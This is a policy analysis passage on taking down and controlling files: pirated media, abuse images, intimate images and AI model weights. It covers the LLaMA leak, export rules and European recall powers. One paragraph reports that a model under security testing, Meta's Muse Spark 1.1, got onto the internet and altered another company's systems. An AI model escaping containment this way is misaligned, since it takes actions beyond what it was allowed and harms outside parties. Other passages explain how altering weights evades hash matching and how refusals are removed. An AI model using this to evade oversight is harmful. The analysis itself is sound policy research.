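Google removes links from its search results under the same law, but the files stay where they are. By 28 November 2026, copyright owners had asked Google to remove 21.3 billion links, including 5.25 billion that year, according to Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*. Of the 3.4 billion links reported after 3 May, Google removed 2.18 billion. Another 1.14 billion were not in its index, and Google blocks such links from ever appearing in results.

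Software sends most of these reports. *A DMCA "Bot War"*, published by TorrentFreak, attributes more than 3.2 billion of the links reported in 2025 to Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers. In early October 2026, Link-Busters went from reporting about 10 million links a day to fewer than 25,000, for unknown reasons. The total number of links reported to Google that month fell by more than a quarter, though book piracy presumably did not fall with it.

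### Mistaken and dishonest notices

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield tried to measure how often notices are wrong. They used Lumen, a public archive to which Google sends the notices it receives. Their data covered six months and included 288,675 notices, which contained about 108 million requests because a single notice can list thousands of links (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017, *Takedown in two worlds*). They drew a random sample of 1,827 requests and compared the work named in each with the material it targeted.

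Almost 30 per cent of the requests were questionable. Only about 4 per cent targeted material that plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. The rest were doubtful for reasons such as possible fair use, which American law permits without the owner's consent. Because a questionable request may still be valid, the share of lawful material removed was probably much lower than 30 per cent. A second sample, of 1,732 requests, also contained many questionable ones, and both people and software made mistakes.

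*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a critical post from Nova Southeastern University, objects that most notices in Lumen went to Google, so the results may not apply to other services. The data are also from 2013, and the error rate may have fallen since, because Link-Busters concentrates on a small number of pirate libraries, which lowers the risk of error. Google took no action on about 3 per cent of links in 2025, but it probably reviews most requests automatically and would miss subtler mistakes. At five billion links a year, even a 1 per cent error rate would affect 50 million links.

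Some people send takedown notices they know are false. In June 2026 someone using the name DRF Corporation claimed that Press Gazette, a British trade publication, had copied an article criticising a casino marketing company from a Reddit post on another subject. Google removed the article from its search results and restored it a few days later. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that DRF had filed more than 10,000 requests, and that freelancers sell takedowns for as little as €20. In other cases people copied an article, gave the copy an earlier date and accused the real author of infringement.

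A person who knowingly lies in a notice is liable for damages, but the victim has to find that person first. Google acknowledges that it cannot always verify a request. Search Engine Journal's *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google* reports that Google also cannot always warn a site's owner before removing a page. Press Gazette learned from other people that its pages had been removed.

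### Why removed files come back

A takedown notice identifies a copy by its location, so if a user uploads the same film to a new location, the copyright owner must send another notice. Whole sites can also move to new addresses. Three of the ten domains most often reported to Google in 2026 belonged to one pirate library, Anna's Archive, and each drew about 84 million reports.

Copyright owners have therefore asked for a "staydown" duty, which would require a host that has removed a file to keep out further copies. The host would need to check every upload against a list of forbidden works, and section 512 does not require such checks. Urban and colleagues found that a few large services had already replaced notice and takedown with such filters. Smaller hosts might struggle to pay for them.

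A filter can recognise a song but not the circumstances that make a copy lawful. The same thirty seconds of music might be piracy in one video, fair use in a review and licensed in an advertisement. Uploaders would need a way to appeal, especially under a staydown rule, where the filter would block the file before anyone saw it.

### Matching images of child sexual abuse

The legality of sharing images of child sexual abuse depends much less on circumstances. Nearly every country bans them, and no uploader can claim a licence or fair use. Companies can therefore remove copies automatically with little risk of removing something lawful.

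They do this by hash matching. The simplest kind of hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Identical files give the same string, but changing one pixel of a picture produces a completely different string. Programs such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA instead compute a perceptual hash, which describes what a picture looks like. In a basic version, the program shrinks the picture to a small grid and records the pattern of light and dark. A resized or slightly brightened copy has nearly the same pattern, so the program can still match it to the original.

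The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit organisation, shares hashes of known abuse images with companies. Once one person has confirmed that an image shows abuse, many services can find copies without anyone looking at the image again. American law requires a company that finds such an image to report it to the centre, which passes reports to the police.

The law does not require companies to search, partly because the US Constitution restricts government searches. If the government forced a company to scan its users' files, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and exclude the evidence because there was no warrant. The lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn warns in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) that a settlement over Pornhub's failure to block abuse images has endangered prosecutions.

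Hash matching detects many copies of known abuse images, but the number of matches does not measure how much abuse it prevents. One widely shared picture can produce thousands of reports, all concerning one victim. If a messaging company encrypts its users' messages so that it cannot read them, its reports will fall even if people send as many images as before. The method also misses new images until someone finds them and adds them to the database. Its clearest benefits are that it stops copies from circulating on the services that use it and gives the police leads, which sometimes help them stop an abuser.

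### The Take It Down Act

In May 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which extended notice and takedown to intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The Act made publishing these images a crime immediately and gave platforms a year to prepare for removal requests. Since 19 May 2026 platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

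The duty covers sites and apps that mainly carry material posted by users, and sites that regularly publish such images. The Act goes further than section 512 by requiring platforms to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, but it falls short of a full staydown rule because it doesn't cover altered copies. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reports that the FTC advises platforms to use hashing against new uploads.

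The FTC started with warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites, which turn pictures of clothed people into sexual images, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). Prosecutors have moved faster. Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* reports a first criminal conviction and the seizure of two domains that carried faked images. These actions show that the authorities are using the law, but not how quickly ordinary platforms respond to victims. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints about sites that missed the deadline.

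Critics worry about false requests, because the Act has no counter-notice procedure and does not define a "valid" request. Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* describes two readings: a request might be valid once it contains all the required information, or only if the image falls under the Act. Under the first reading, a politician could use a false request to remove an embarrassing but lawful image. Under the second, the platform has 48 hours to decide whether the person consented, which the image may not show. A platform that fears the penalty will probably remove the image either way.

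Fast removal is easier to justify for intimate images than for films, because a studio can recover lost sales in court, while money does little to help someone whose intimate pictures have spread among colleagues and family. Congress could have kept the deadline and also added a penalty for false requests and a way to restore lawful images.

### When takedown works

Takedown works best when software can recognise the file, nearly everyone agrees that it is illegal, and most people get it from a few hosts. Known abuse images meet the first two conditions, and the third on large services. Software can recognise pirated films too, but a host may not know whether a particular use is lawful, and many pirate sites ignore complaints. With intimate images, the host often has to take the complainant's word about consent.

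Most people look for model weights on a few large sites such as Hugging Face, which makes notice and takedown fairly practical. But governments disagree about which models are too dangerous to publish, which is a much bigger obstacle. The same open-weight model may help a hospital summarise records and a criminal write malicious software. A host in one country may have to delete a file that companies in another country use every day.

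### Why an altered model escapes a fingerprint

A host could still keep a list of the hashes of banned weights files. This would catch anyone who uploaded an exact copy, probably including many casual users. But people alter weights all the time for ordinary reasons, and each alteration changes the hash.

Many users convert a model to lower precision so that it fits on a cheaper machine. A developer might publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which a user rounds to 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so rounding changes nearly every stored number. The file shrinks to about a quarter of its size, but the model behaves much as before. A host could add popular conversions to its list of known files, but anyone could avoid a match by changing one weight.

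Users can also merge two models of the same design, for example by averaging their weights, so that a weight of 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.6. The merged model may keep some abilities of both, but its hash differs from both of theirs.

Fine-tuning changes many weights by small amounts. Someone who fine-tunes a model can publish just the changes in a small file called an adapter, which other users apply to the original. The host then has a lawful model it recognises and an adapter it has never seen, and only the combination is dangerous.

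### Recognising a derived model

A perceptual hash can match an edited picture to the original because most of the picture is unchanged. Researchers have proposed similar methods for models. Suppose four weights in a banned model are 0.82, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.57, and someone rounds them to 0.8, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The file's ordinary hash changes, but the pattern of weights is nearly the same. Light fine-tuning also leaves most of the pattern in place. An independently trained model would have an unrelated pattern, so a close match across billions of weights is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

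Someone trying to hide a model's origin can rearrange its units and their connections, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. Some methods therefore compare properties that rearrangement does not affect, or run the original and the suspected copy on the same text and compare their internal activity. A developer can also train a model before release to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. A host can then test a suspected copy by entering the prompt, though further training may remove the response.

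These checks take more work than matching pictures. The host needs the original weights or measurements taken from them, and has to process files of many gigabytes. A merged model may only partly resemble the banned one, so someone has to decide how much resemblance counts as a match. An uploader can also encrypt the file and share the password elsewhere, which defeats any method that has to read the weights.

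Even a perfect test of whether a model's weights came from a banned model would not reliably show whether the model is dangerous. A copy retrained to remove the dangerous ability would still match the banned model, while a new model trained to imitate the banned model's answers could have the same ability but share none of its weights.

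## Model files that leaked, were withdrawn or were outlawed

Companies and lawmakers have tried several of these tactics on AI models. Meta sent copyright notices after someone leaked its LLaMA model in 2023, hosts and makers have since withdrawn image models, and the British Parliament has outlawed models built to generate images of child sexual abuse. These cases are more direct evidence about weights than evidence from guns or films, though hardly anyone measured the results.

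### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA. The company shared the code and training details but gave the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. Someone leaked the weights to the public a week later, on 3 March, according to Björkegren (2026) in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*.

Meta could check who received the file but not what they did with it, and the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved applicant independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights. With 100 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent. With 1,000 it is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. A developer could deter leaks by giving each applicant a slightly different copy that identifies its recipient, but this would not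 deter a hacker who steals a researcher's copy.

Meta then sent copyright notices asking hosts to remove the copies, but this did not remove copies from people's own computers, and anyone determined to get LLaMA still could. On 18 July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, with weights that anyone could download. Developers built many variants of both models, and Meta reported in 2024 that people had downloaded its Llama models nearly 350 million times.

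Nobody seems to have measured how many people the notices deterred, or whether anyone used the leaked model to do harm they could not have done otherwise. After July, finding out would have been almost impossible, because people who wanted such a model could get a better one from an official source. The leak did not necessarily cause the open release, since Meta may have had commercial reasons for it.

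### Whether copyright covers weights

A takedown notice under American law is valid only for copyrighted material, so Meta's notices depended on its owning a copyright in LLaMA's weights. American courts do not appear to have decided whether a developer can copyright a model's weights.

American copyright protects original works by human authors. It covers the code that engineers write to train a model, but the training algorithm sets the weights, not the engineers. The cost of training does not help the developer's claim to the weights, because the Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that labour and expense alone do not make a work copyrightable.

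A developer could argue that copyright covers its weights because its engineers chose the training data and the model's design, much as a photographer chooses the subject and the light before the camera records the picture. It could add that copyright protects object code, which a program generates from source code. But object code is a translation of what a programmer wrote, whereas weights depend heavily on training data, most of which other people wrote. The comparison with photography is better, though an engineer's choices are usually harder to see in the weights than a photographer's are in the picture.

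This doubt may not have mattered much in 2023, since hosts seldom question a notice. But if an uploader had filed a counter-notice, Meta would have had to sue or let the file return, and a developer unsure of its copyright might prefer not to test the claim in court.

Without copyright, a developer could still sue an approved applicant who broke the terms of access, if it could identify the person. But strangers who downloaded the leaked file had not agreed to any terms. The restrictive licences on some open-weight models are likewise harder to enforce against someone who got the file from a third party.

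Copyright would be a poor basis for a safety rule even if it clearly covered weights, because the owner decides whether to enforce it. A government that considered LLaMA dangerous could not have sent takedown notices on Meta's behalf or used copyright to stop Meta from publishing Llama 2.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight model that generates pictures from written descriptions. In 2024 the company Runway deleted the Hugging Face repository where it had distributed the model. Other users already had copies, and one of them uploaded one to the same site. Developers whose software downloaded the file from Runway's page only had to change the address.

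The deletion also left the model's fine-tuned variants online. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) cites a count of more than 100,000 fine-tuned variants of Stable Diffusion models on one site, Civitai. A complete variant runs without the original file, but an adapter, a small file that holds only the changes, needs it. Most people who use adapters probably already have the original.

Runway itself stopped supplying the model, which may have been all it wanted. It could have reduced use much more if it had acted before other people copied the file and built on it. Nobody seems to have measured the model's use before and after the withdrawal. Downloads from the mirror would not show the change, because they leave out everyone who kept an old copy.

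### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a popular site for sharing image models, especially variants and adapters. Someone can train an adapter on photographs of one person, and anyone who combines it with a general image model can make new pictures of that person.

Two studies examined how common such files were. *Deepfakes on Demand* collected every model variant on Civitai tagged "Celebrity" and found that nearly all were meant to produce realistic images of identifiable people. It then searched their descriptions for signs that the maker intended sexual use. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804, about 15 per cent, were adapters flagged as copying a real person's likeness. That figure doesn't measure how many abusive images were made, because some of the adapters may have been used for parody or harmless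 fan art, while a single one could have produced thousands of sexual images.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images of real people, under pressure from its payment processors. Civitai had to pay for storage and traffic, unlike an uploader who gives files away, and it sold memberships and credits. Payment processors could therefore change the rules for the whole site without going to court, and faster than any legislature could. They have no such power over a peer-to-peer network or a host with another source of income.

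This kind of private pressure also harms lawful users. A payment firm earns little from any one site, so it has no reason to distinguish a satirist's model from an abuser's. Someone who loses a lawful file this way may have no one to appeal to.

The ban did not remove copies that people had already downloaded. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* cites an investigation that found about 5,000 deepfake models had moved to Hugging Face. That is roughly 15 per cent of the number in the earlier survey, though the two counts used different methods. The owners of the rest could have kept them on private disks or shared them in private groups. The paper also warns that models can survive in obscured forms. A model that no longer carries a celebrity's name is harder for a casual user to find, which somewhat benefits the person it depicts.

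Neither study repeated its count on several hosts after the ban, so the drop in the total supply is unknown. A researcher could count models of real people on the main hosts before and after such a ban, and use models of fictional characters, which the ban did not cover, as the control group. The researcher could no longer rely on the "Celebrity" tag to find models of real people, because uploaders now have a reason to leave it off, and would have to examine what each model produces. The count would still not measure how many images people made in private.

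### Britain's offence of making or keeping an abuse-image model

British law already made it a crime to create, possess or share AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but not to have a model specialised in making them. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes offenders who train ordinary models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and works to have them removed, discovered a web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

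The Home Office announced a new offence in February 2025, in *Britain's leading the way protecting children from online predators*. Parliament put it in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), with parallel sections for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A person can commit the offence in two ways:

- by making or adapting a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in making their creation easier;
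- by possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that someone made or adapted for that use.

A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence can cover a full set of weights, a small adapter or a website that runs the model for customers. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the images include realistic pictures as well as drawings and cartoons that are already illegal. The Scottish version covers only photographs and images that look like photographs. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies that act abroad. Managers who knowingly allow their company to commit it are guilty too.

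The Act puts the burden of proving a defence on the accused. Someone who possessed or supplied a model has a defence if they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. So does someone who was sent a model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people working to prevent or investigate crime.

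A host is not guilty if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out. This resembles notice and takedown, except that a host that knows and does nothing risks a criminal conviction instead of damages. The host does not have to search for such models, but it may struggle to check a complaint about one, because running the model could produce an illegal image. A cautious host will probably delete the file on suspicion, which would harm few legitimate users.

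Developers had the same problem when they tested their own products. Testing whether a general image model can produce abuse images requires trying to make one, which is a crime. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) therefore proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to run these tests. The Act includes such a power, which ministers can also use to let suitable organisations possess the specialised models.

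### When the offence begins, and what it could achieve

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but ministers decide when most of its provisions take effect. The first group came into force on 29 June. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for the police, lists measures on "purported intimate image generators" in that group, but not the offence on child abuse models. On 25 August, the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked that offence as not in force in any part of the United Kingdom, so nobody could yet be prosecuted under it. Some press reports that summer described such models as already illegal.

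Meanwhile, the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The offence had not yet come into force, so these figures cannot measure its effect. Even once it is in force, such figures will be hard to interpret, because they do not show whether a specialised model or an ordinary one made each image.

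The offence could help the police most when they find a specialised model on a suspect's computer but no images, perhaps because the suspect deleted them. Finding the model is harder. The same Act lets border officers make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains abuse material. A scan then takes about 15 seconds, but it recognises only files already in a national database of abuse images. It would therefore miss a model unless the authorities added models to the database, and even then it could miss an altered one.

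American courts might strike down a similar possession offence. In October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects a person who keeps AI-generated abuse images at home, if the images depict no real person and never leave the house. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) argues that British law has no comparable protection. If an American may keep such images, a judge could also doubt a ban on keeping a model that makes them. The ruling would offer much less protection to someone who sells such a model, or has one trained on pictures of a real child.

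### Why a general-purpose model is harder to outlaw

The British offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do. Prosecutors can prove this from evidence outside the weights, such as the training pictures, the file's name or a sales advertisement. They do not have to measure how capable the model is. Parliament also had little reason to worry about lawful users, since the images are illegal to make and hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a model specialised in them.

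The same wording excludes ordinary models. The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models to produce abuse images. A general image model may also be able to produce them, but its developer did not make it for that purpose. Someone who uses an unmodified model to create an abuse image is guilty of making the image, but possessing the model remains legal. Some cases are less clear. For example, if someone adapted a model for adult pornography and found that it also generated images of children, a court would have to decide what the adaptation was for.

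A legislature could copy this wording for other dangers, for example by making it a crime to adapt a model for building biological weapons. Such a law would be fairly easy to write and would affect few honest people, though it would need a defence for authorised safety testers. But it would not cover the case that worries many advocates of restrictions, in which a company releases a capable general model for good reasons and a stranger uses it to plan an attack, because the company had no criminal purpose and the attacker may not have needed to adapt the model.

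To cover that case, a law would have to define the danger by what the model can do. Someone would have to choose the tests, set the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish, and decide how much further training a tester should try before calling a model safe. A model that passed could still become dangerous if someone found a better way to fine-tune it. The law would also take the model away from biologists and programmers who had done nothing wrong, so legislators would need much better evidence of harm than for a model that exists only to produce abuse images.

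## Export controls and release rules for model weights

The United States has written one rule that defined dangerous weights by the amount of computing used to train a model, a rough measure of its ability, without testing what the model could do. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring export licences for the weights of the most advanced models, under a new classification called 4E091.

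### How classification 4E091 worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many.

Anyone sending such weights abroad needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse. The main exception was for companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries, such as Britain and Japan, if they took specified security measures. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls. It added no restriction on foreigners who used a model through an app or programming interface.

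The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights through a single leak might keep the model's full abilities permanently. It did not restrict weaker models because their weights were already stored around the world. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the bureau believed that no existing model met the threshold for control but expected some to reach it soon.

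### Why the rule exempted published weights

A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but not to post them online for anyone to download. The same department's rule on gun files, 15 CFR 734.7(c), keeps a machine-ready file under control even after it is published.

The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". For example, small research groups could study the safety of open models, and small companies had used them to build translation software.

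This followed the advice of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president. In July 2024 its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not yet restrict the weights themselves. The advice depended on evidence that could change, so the government would have to keep collecting it.

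The bureau also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. A foreign developer could therefore have loosened the American rule by releasing a strong model. If, to use invented figures, a foreign company had published a model as capable as one that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, an American company would not have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

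### The rescission of May 2025

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole framework and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited burdens on companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the framework had treated as second-tier. Those countries mainly objected to the framework's limits on chips, and the announcement did not discuss weights.

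The department did not complete the formal rescission. In February 2026 it sent the White House a regulation that would have removed parts of the framework, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that on 12 May the Government Accountability Office found that the instruction not to enforce the framework was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) reported in mid-2026 that the framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, so classification 4E091 remained in the regulations although no one was enforcing it.

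President Trump also revoked the executive order under which the telecommunications agency had written its report. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 went beyond the agency's advice by telling the government to encourage open-weight models. The government still does some monitoring. Its evaluators tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), and called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release in June 2026. They judged it comparable to an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

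That same month the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that led the company to disable two models worldwide. The letter restricted access to a service, which the 2025 framework had not done; it had restricted only the export of weights. The letter was also unpublished, so other developers could not learn from it what might bring them a similar order.

### Kimi K3 and the Entity List

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Within a day, it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 to become the first Chinese model to lead a prominent coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

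American companies were already using Chinese models because they were cheap and good enough. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials feared that companies would depend on these models. They also accused Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the improvements in its Kimi K3 model.

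ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report, says officials were considering procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings instead of a ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also looked at adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods or technology.

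Adding a company to the US Entity List would do little to stop people from downloading its models, because the listing restricts what Americans send to the company, and someone who downloads published weights sends it very little. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet it released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use the model. A listing could still make it harder for the company to buy chips, and cautious American companies might stop using its models.

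### The industry letter of July 2026

On 24 July, more than 250 companies and organisations defended open weights in a letter that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked for targeted rules against unlawful distillation that would not restrict ordinary distillation.

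The signatories accepted that a developer loses control of published weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outsiders can find and repair faults in open models, and that relying on a few closed suppliers is also dangerous. Many signatories have a commercial interest in free models, because they sell the chips and cloud services that run the models or build products on them.

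Their weakest argument is that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That approach works better for a hosted service, which its operator can change after an accident, than for a file that nobody can recall.

### The case for reviewing open models

The Trump administration has a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of AI models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but wants Congress to require the same review for open and closed models and to ban any model that fails.

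MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he sees no reason why that should excuse the new version from testing; if anything, publication makes testing beforehand more important.

Reviewers can test an open model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b, to measure what users could make it do. This answers critics who say that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its refusals, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy gives them a weaker answer, that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models. That is true, but a company that hosts a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer.

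A ban would also have to be enforceable. MacCarthy argues that people get open models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. His argument is reasonable for the largest models. Even rounded to 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. But this control would not stop people from running a small model on a laptop or renting computers from a foreign company. MacCarthy accepts that American law stops at the border and proposes cooperation with China on narrow, shared dangers such as biological weapons.

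### The American position in December 2026

As of early December, the federal government had no general ban on publishing model weights or downloading Chinese ones. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November, describes a milder plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials had discussed the plan but not decided whether to adopt it. Two House committee chairmen were also investigating companies' use of Chinese models.

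The administration had meanwhile moved to limit Chinese developers' access to computing power. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that new rules on renting advanced American chips remotely took effect on 19 November. They cover certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China. Guidance issued on 1 December gave some operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

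This may slow future releases. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major models could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Zhipu's next model was already late, and one source thought the rules could delay it until 2027. These are insiders' forecasts, and Chinese chips may replace some of the lost computing. The rules also don't restrict Kimi K3, which people can already download.

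### China's own draft controls

China may restrict its models before the United States does. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring an export licence for the weights and other core technology of a Chinese model that meets any of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures.

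The first test uses the same threshold as 4E091. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model was thought to have reached that threshold by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed two trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they often build very large models that use only a small fraction of their weights at a time and take less computing to train than their size suggests. A rule based on computing alone would therefore have missed the model that alarmed Washington.

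The draft exempts technology that is already public, including open-source releases, so it would not affect existing copies of Kimi K3. It is less clear whether a developer would need a licence to publish a new model. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that open-sourced technology may qualify for automatic authorisation, which could make the licence a formality. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish powerful models before the rules are final.

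The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. But developers have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) explains that the uncertainty affects businesses that run the models on their own machines.

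### What Europe can do about a published model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including foreign developers, but it exempts developers of open-source models from some duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or companies that build on the model, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

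These exemptions do not apply to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though the developer can contest the presumption. ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act would cover those models. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

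Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer of a closed model can comply by switching off access in Europe, but the developer of an open model can only delete its own download page and warn the customers it knows about. Someone else may then upload the model again, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

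The Commission has even less power over copies outside Europe. European law does not require a company in Texas to stop running a recalled model for American customers. A recall could still keep law-abiding European companies from using the model. The Act probably has more influence before release, when a developer that wants to do business in Europe has reason to finish its tests and avoid a fine.

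### Restricting the first release or the download

A government can also try to stop its own residents from obtaining foreign weights. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban importing AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, which would probably cover downloading a Chinese model's weights. Wilful violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in January 2027.

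These approaches bind very different people:

| Rule | Who must obey | Who could still get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| American licence for a first release (hypothetical) | American developers | Nobody outside the company, unless someone leaks or steals them |
| China's draft licence | Chinese developers | Anyone, if the model is already public |
| European recall | The model's developer | Anyone who has a copy or finds another source |
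| Hawley's import ban | People and companies in the United States | Everyone abroad, and Americans who ignore the law |

An American rule on the first release of model weights would apply to only a few companies, but it would not stop the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing its next model. American companies that wanted open weights would have more reason to choose a Chinese model. A ban on downloads would cover foreign models too, but it would make millions of Americans potential offenders and raise the question of whether they have a free-speech right to receive weights.

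A download ban would also be better at keeping American businesses from depending on Chinese technology than at stopping someone from using a model to build a weapon. Companies like Airbnb would obey a ban, and might respond to a disclosure rule. But a ban would mostly stop people who were never going to build a weapon, and it would not apply to an attacker abroad. Only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can keep the weights from attackers at home and abroad.

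## How model weights differ from gun files and pirated media

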